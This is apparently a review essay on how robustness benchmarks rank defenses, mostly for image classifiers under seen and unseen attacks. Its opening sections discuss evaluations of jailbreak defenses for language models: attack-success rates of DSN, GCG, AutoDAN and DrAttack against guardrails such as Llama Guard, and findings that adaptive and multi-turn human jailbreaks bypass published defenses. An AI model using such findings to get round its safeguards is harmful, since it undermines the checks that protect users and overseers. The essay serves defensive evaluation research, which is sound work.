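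The choice of grader changed the ranking when Niloy and Rahaman compared seven language models without added defenses. One grader searched each answer for refusal phrases, and the other was a language model that judged the content. The rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is about 0.38. Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest attack success rate under the content grader, 18.4%, but the highest under the phrase search, 40.8%.

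The phrase search matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly ones. Removing those 49 from the model's 102 counted successes lowers its attack success rate to 21.2%, which would move it from seventh to fourth if the other models' rates stayed the same. The content grader isn't a reliable reference either, because Niloy and Rahaman hadn't validated it against human labels and it is Phi-4, one of the seven models in the comparison.

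Luo and Han checked their grader by hand, and it agreed with their labels on 82% of sampled answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They deliberately included some answers with doubtful labels, so typical agreement may be higher. Errors of this size can't explain a jump from 1% to 100%, but they could easily change the order of Llama Guard, GuardReasoner and the version of WildGuard that reads answers under DSN, which succeeds against each of them 13% or 14% of the time.

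### Where the parallel with image classifiers fails

A perplexity filter that stops only improbable text, like a classifier trained on a single norm, does well against one type of change and may do little against another. But a language-model defense's performance also depends on the model it protects. Against the DSN attack, in-context defense, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt, ranks ninth of the 12 defenses on Vicuna, where the attack succeeds 68% of the time, and first on GPT-3.5, where it succeeds 1% of the time. The two models' rankings agree less under DSN (rho = 0.60) than under the other four attacks (rho = 0.81 to 0.97).

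Most of these comparisons also use attacks that weren't designed against the defenses being tested. Luo and Han chose their five attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, and they warn that this choice could miss attacks that target a particular defense. For each model, Wang and colleagues tested every guardrail on the same GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts. The equivalent test for image classifiers would reuse image changes computed on an undefended network, which is a much weaker test than running AutoAttack on the defended one.

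Stronger testing substantially raises attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-evaluated twelve published defenses and found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defenses and found markedly higher success rates for people working over several turns than for automated attacks. Neither result by itself shows whether the ranking of the defenses changed.

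There is even less evidence on newer models. Attacks on the strongest proprietary models almost never succeeded in Luo and Han's pilot runs, so they compared individual defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They then tested three combinations of defenses on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, using 200 harmful requests. The three combinations kept their original order on both models when ranked by average reduction in attack success, but the top two differed by only 0.2 points on Gemini.

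## Do the reversals show overfitting to the evaluated threat model?

Some reversals do show overfitting to the evaluated threat model. The clearest case is L∞ training at large budgets, where further gains on the seen attack came with losses on unseen ones. Most of the leaderboard evidence is weaker, because higher-ranked defenses usually do better on unseen attacks too, though by a smaller margin than on the seen one. A reversal could also come from how a network trains, from which networks researchers keep, or from a limit that applies to all networks, so the term "overfitting" is misleading if it suggests a single cause.

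### Three explanations and what they predict

The first possible cause is specialization during training. Adversarial training lowers the loss on one attack's changes to the images, so a network may come to rely on features that only that attack leaves intact. The best evidence is the budget experiment in the earlier ImageNet-UA paper. As the L∞ training budget grew, the L∞ score kept rising after mUAR, the average score on unseen attacks, had begun to fall. The paper suggests that L∞ training at large budgets begins to "heavily fit" L∞ distortions at the expense of generalization.

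After training, researchers select the methods and settings that score well on a leaderboard. Someone choosing among those networks by L∞ score would take the one trained at a budget of 16 and would not notice that it scores 4.8 points lower on unseen attacks than the one trained at a budget of 4.

Such selection effects are well known elsewhere in machine learning. Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, ranks entries on a public leaderboard during a contest and decides the final ranking on separate, private test data. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) cites many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts the competitions where public and private scores differ most. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the top entry on the public leaderboard had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending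 on the measure. Chance alone would produce some of that drop, since the top entry on any test was probably a little lucky.

The third explanation is an unavoidable trade-off, in which no network could be best against both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for one simple kind of data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mechanism for ordinary changes in data. If cows appear on grass and camels on sand in one set of pictures, and the other way round in another, a classifier that uses the background will gain accuracy on one set and lose it on the other.

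The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Training harder on one attack | Later publication | Joint training on two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Scores on unseen attacks eventually fall | No effect, unless later models train harder | Restores robustness to the added attack |
| Selection | No effect unless someone picks the winners | Lower unseen scores than earlier models with the same seen score | No effect unless the leaderboard includes both attacks |
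| Trade-off | Scores on unseen attacks fall once the network is near the limit | Unseen scores fall once the best models are near the limit | No network matches the specialists on both attacks |

These causes can also work together. Specialization could produce networks that do well against only one attack, and selection could then move them to the top of a leaderboard.

### Why a growing gap is not enough

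Li and colleagues point out that models with higher scores on the seen attack lose more robustness under unfamiliar conditions, which they describe as diminishing returns. In their table of 20 CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞, the top model scores 70.7% on the seen attack and averages 35.8% on the six unseen ones, a gap of 34.9 points. The bottom model scores 43.3% and 24.8%, a gap of 18.5 points.

That sounds like overfitting, but the top model is still 11.0 points better on unseen attacks. If unseen scores follow a line a + b × seen, then

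gap = seen − unseen = (1 − b) × seen − a

Suppose each extra point on the seen attack comes with b extra points on unseen attacks. When b is between 0 and 1, models that score higher on the seen attack also score higher on unseen ones, but the gap between their seen and unseen scores is larger. Here the top model leads by 27.4 points on the seen attack and 11.0 on unseen ones, so b is about 0.4. The rankings would reverse in general only if b were negative.

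In proportional terms the gap hardly grows. The bottom model's unseen score is 57% of its seen score, and the top model's is 51%.

A low slope makes the ranking more fragile. With a slope of b = 0.4, a lead of 2.5 points on the seen attack predicts a lead of only one point on the unseen average, which ordinary scatter can easily outweigh. Many pairs of defenses can then switch places even if training for the seen attack never lowered any defense's unseen score.

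Nor do all three of the published tables have a low slope:

| Table | Top model's lead, seen | Top model's lead, unseen | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 27.4 | 11.0 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, trained on L∞ | 14.1 | 7.1 | 0.50 |

These slopes are rough because they come from only the top and bottom models in each table. Even so, the L2-trained models show no sign of diminishing returns.

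### Which improvements carry over?

A single slope also hides large differences between ways of raising the seen score. Li and colleagues publish several comparisons in which most of the training setup stays the same:

| Change | Gain on seen attack | Gain on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic training images | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Adding real training images | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Replacing random cropping with AutoAugment | 2.7 | 2.6 |
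| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, ImageNet | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt, small to large, ImageNet | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-106-16 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

None of these changes lowers the unseen average, but making the WideResNet about eleven times larger adds almost four points on the seen attack and practically nothing on the others. That fits a mild definition of overfitting, in which robustness improves on the evaluated attack but not elsewhere. A leaderboard still ranks the larger network higher, which is probably the best argument for selection among published models.

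It also supports *MultiRobustBench*'s claim that larger models are more likely to overfit to seen attacks. The WideResNets fit that claim better than some of the benchmark's own networks, which did worse on the seen attack at larger sizes.

### A rising trend can hide a falling one

The positive slope across Li and colleagues' models doesn't rule out specialization, because the most relevant setting, the training budget, was 8/255 for all 396 of their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models. In the earlier ImageNet-UA results, the decline appeared only when the training budget varied.

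Teney and colleagues show how a choice of models can hide a negative relationship between accuracy on images like the training data and accuracy on images from elsewhere. They used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, those that were more accurate on images like the training data were usually less accurate on images from elsewhere.

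The inverse correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data disappeared among classifiers trained for ten epochs, pooled across all ten pretrained networks. Their accuracy on familiar data was nearly constant, while their accuracy on unfamiliar data varied widely. The correlation became much clearer with a training method that pushes classifiers to use different features. Inverse correlations of varying strength also appeared on four of five other datasets.

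Their experiments show how the slope can be positive across 396 models and partly negative across six, because the models in the large collection differ mainly in quality while those in the small one differ mainly in training strength. The experiments involve changes in data, though, so they don't show that attack types behave the same way. Varying the budget within each of Li and colleagues' architectures would test this directly.

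### Testing specialization and the trade-off

Selection can't explain the decline in the earlier ImageNet-UA, because its designers report every budget they trained at. Specialization and a trade-off can each explain it, but either effect must depend on the attack used in training, since raising the L2 budget caused almost no decline.

Joint training comes closer to distinguishing specialization from a trade-off. Adding L2 attacks to the training of the L∞ network at a budget of 16 raised its mUAR by 13.4 points, as expected from specialization, but lowered its L∞ score by 7.6 points, as expected from a trade-off. No network trained on L∞, L2 or both scores above 82 on L∞ while also scoring above 43 on mUAR.

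That could be a real limit, or the best that a ResNet-50 can do with this training data. One could test this by repeating the joint training with larger networks and more images, and comparing each network with specialists of the same size. If the 7.6-point shortfall on L∞ shrank towards zero, the trade-off would be avoidable.

Other results suggest that most defenses are well short of any such limit. Extra training images raised scores on both seen and unseen attacks in the table above, and the regularized L2 training described earlier did better than plain L2 training under all four attacks tested. Neither improvement would be possible at a true limit. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 also did far better under L1 and L∞ together than is possible in their simple model.

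Specialization alone doesn't easily explain one result from joint training. Li and colleagues tested MSD+REx, which trains on several attacks and uses a technique meant to help networks generalize to new ones. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 43.3% on the L∞ attack and averaged 26.1% on the six unseen attacks, compared with 49.4% and 27.9% for plain L∞ training. If narrow training were the only problem, broader training should have raised the unseen average. However, the generalization technique may itself have lowered the scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader training.

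### What new test images showed about overfitting

Researchers have used the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years, which could have made their classifiers good at those images and little else. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

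They split the change in a model's error into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between error on the old test images and error on all images of that kind. Tuning a model to the old test set widens it.
- The distribution gap comes from the new images being systematically harder or easier.
- The generalization gap is the sampling error of the new test set.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, though its accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%. The printed ImageNet results include only small swaps near the top, such as one model rising from fourth to first.

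Recent models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If repeated use of the old test set had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, since researchers had had longer to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that slightly harder images were the more likely cause. Overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but that wouldn't change their ranking.

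By the same test, unseen attacks look worse than new images, because the slope for L∞-trained models is only 0.4. Part of that difference comes from the scale, since a model near 100% has little room to improve, which compresses differences between good models on the old test set. Recht and colleagues also fitted their data on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left.

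Calculated from the first and last models in each published table, the CIFAR-10 slope for new images falls from 1.75 in percentage points to 1.00 on the probit scale, where the ImageNet slope is 0.97. The slope for unseen attacks is still only 0.44 on the probit scale, so the choice of scale does not explain the diminishing returns on those attacks.

They still don't prove overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which images vary in difficulty and networks vary in skill. If difficulty has variance σ₁² on the old test and σ₂² on the new one, the slope on the probit scale is

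u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

A slope of 0.44 requires σ₂² + 1 to be about five times σ₁² + 1. That is plausible for an average over six attacks, some of which defeat nearly every network while others are fairly easy to resist. In this calculation, no network has adapted to anything, and the better network always scores higher. Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, but it shows that diminishing returns can occur without overfitting.

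### Why the comparison carries over only in part

L∞ leaderboards have probably not overfitted to the 10,000 test images they use. Li and colleagues ran the seen attack on many sets of altered or new images, including CIFAR10.1, the new CIFAR-10 test set from Recht's group. For most of these sets, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the other set with an R² above 0.9, and CIFAR10.1 isn't among the exceptions they name.

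A drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence of overfitting when the attack type is new than when the test images are new. Nobody is supposed to train on test images, so a model adapts to them only by accident, whereas defenders deliberately train on the attack used for testing. A new attack type also changes the distribution by design, so the drop could reflect either adaptation to the old attack or the difficulty of the new one.

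Recht and colleagues suggest that one reason years of reusing a test set did so little damage is that researchers get only limited feedback from it, similar to the feedback from an algorithm that Blum and Hardt designed to keep competition leaderboards accurate. This explanation doesn't carry over to attack types, because everyone knows which attack a leaderboard uses.

The other reason is that the models may be too similar for selection to matter. The convolutional networks in their study made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, but defenses can differ much more on unseen attacks. For example, HE scores far higher on unseen attacks than an ordinary adversarially trained network with almost the same score on seen attacks, although gradient masking may explain some of the gap.

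Attack types are also harder to sample than images. Researchers can draw 10,000 new images from the same source as the old ones and compute a margin of error, but benchmark designers choose attack types by hand, and no one knows what population a set of six or eight represents.

### Do later defenses do worse on unseen attacks?

Selection predicts that, at the same seen score, later defenses should do worse on unseen attacks. Li and colleagues give publication years for the 20 L∞-trained models in their table, which allows a rough check. Their published results imply that the line fitted to the L∞ models is about

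expected unseen score = 4.8 + 0.47 × seen score

A model's distance from this line shows whether it does better or worse on unseen attacks than expected from its score on seen attacks. Medians limit the influence of HE and AS, whose very high scores on unseen attacks may not be reliable.

| Published | Models | Median seen score | Median unseen score | Median distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
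| 2019–2020 | 8 | 53.7 | 31.2 | −0.9 |
| 2021–2022 | 6 | 65.4 | 33.6 | −2.0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 67.5 | 35.6 | −1.1 |

Unseen scores rose in each period, and the distance from the line didn't steadily worsen. This is mild evidence against selection as a major cause, at least up to 2023. But the table is small, Li and colleagues chose its rows, and later models often had more training data, which could hide a selection effect.

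Fifteen of the 20 models fall below the line, as we would expect if selection affected published defenses. But an ordinary network that Li and colleagues trained themselves also falls below it, by 1.3 points. A few models with very high unseen scores probably pull the line upwards.

A more direct test is to compare published models with models that nobody tuned for a leaderboard. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of 20 architectures. For L∞ training, they saw no evident difference in trend between these networks and the published ones. For L2 training, the two groups differed, but not in the way selection predicts. The fitted line gives an unseen average of 35% for a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to L2 attacks, but the best published model already reaches 36.7% with a seen score of only 85%.

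A proper study of leaderboard entries by year would need several things:

- the date when researchers first released each defense, since publication can come a year or more later;
- one fixed set of unseen attacks, run on every entry and strong enough to rule out gradient masking;
- each model's size, architecture and training data, so that changes in these over time don't look like an effect of date;
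- networks trained with similar methods but never chosen for a leaderboard;
- some attacks that defenders have never had access to.

The main analysis could then fit

unseen = a + b × seen + c × year

along with terms for size and data. Selection predicts a negative c, meaning that a later defense does worse on unseen attacks than an earlier one with the same seen score. If c were close to zero and b were low, the study would point to weak transfer between attacks instead.

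Private attacks matter because developers can also tune defenses to public ones. The clearest warning sign would be scores that rise on public attacks while falling on private ones, a pattern *MS MARCO* describes for private test queries. Attacks can also overfit to defenses. Croce and colleagues note that researchers had tested new L∞ attacks on the same two well-known defenses so often that some attacks may have overfitted to those two.

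### What does a defense promise?

Even a clear reversal does not necessarily mean that a defense is faulty, because its builders may have claimed robustness to only one type of attack. Nicholas Carlini's complaint about DEEPSEC, which Croce and colleagues relay, is based on this point.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the usual claim as a game. The defender knows which changes the attacker may use and trains a model accordingly. The attacker may then search that set of changes by any method. The defender wins if the error under attack and the error on ordinary inputs both stay below agreed limits. A warp is outside the set allowed against an L∞ defense, so the result of using one doesn't count.

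The usual answer is that real attackers don't follow those rules. Dai and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily get past a defense by using a type of attack it doesn't cover. The earlier ImageNet-UA paper gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. On this view, the attacker chooses the threat model, and robustness to a narrow set of attacks is of little use to the person relying on the defense.

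*MultiRobustBench* defines a game that accounts for both positions. It separates the attacks that can occur from the attacks the defender knows about. The two sets may be the same, overlap in part, or have nothing in common. *MultiRobustBench* considers partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, since defenders know some attacks and others will appear later. The defender wins by coming close to the lowest error that any model could achieve on all the attacks that can occur. A real trade-off between attacks would raise that lowest error, so a defense wouldn't be penalized for failing to avoid it.

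Whether a reversal counts as overfitting depends on which attacks the defense is meant to stop. If the claim covers only L∞ attacks, the network trained at an L∞ budget of 16 is better than the one trained at 4, because its L∞ score is 17 points higher and its lower mUAR falls outside the claim. For someone who expects unfamiliar attacks, the lower mUAR is an avoidable loss of protection. More benchmarking won't settle this part of the dispute, because both judgments rest on the same measurements. Developers can at least avoid misleading users by stating the attack type and budget wherever they use the word "robust".

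Dai and colleagues doubt that any fixed model can withstand every present and future attack, so they propose judging defenses by resilience. A resilient defense would stay robust to known attacks, keep some robustness to a new one, remain accurate on ordinary inputs, and recover quickly once the new attack appears. In support, they cite a worst-case robustness of only 3.3% for the best defense in *MultiRobustBench*. That figure is actually a competitiveness ratio, and the defense's accuracy under the worst-case attack is even lower.
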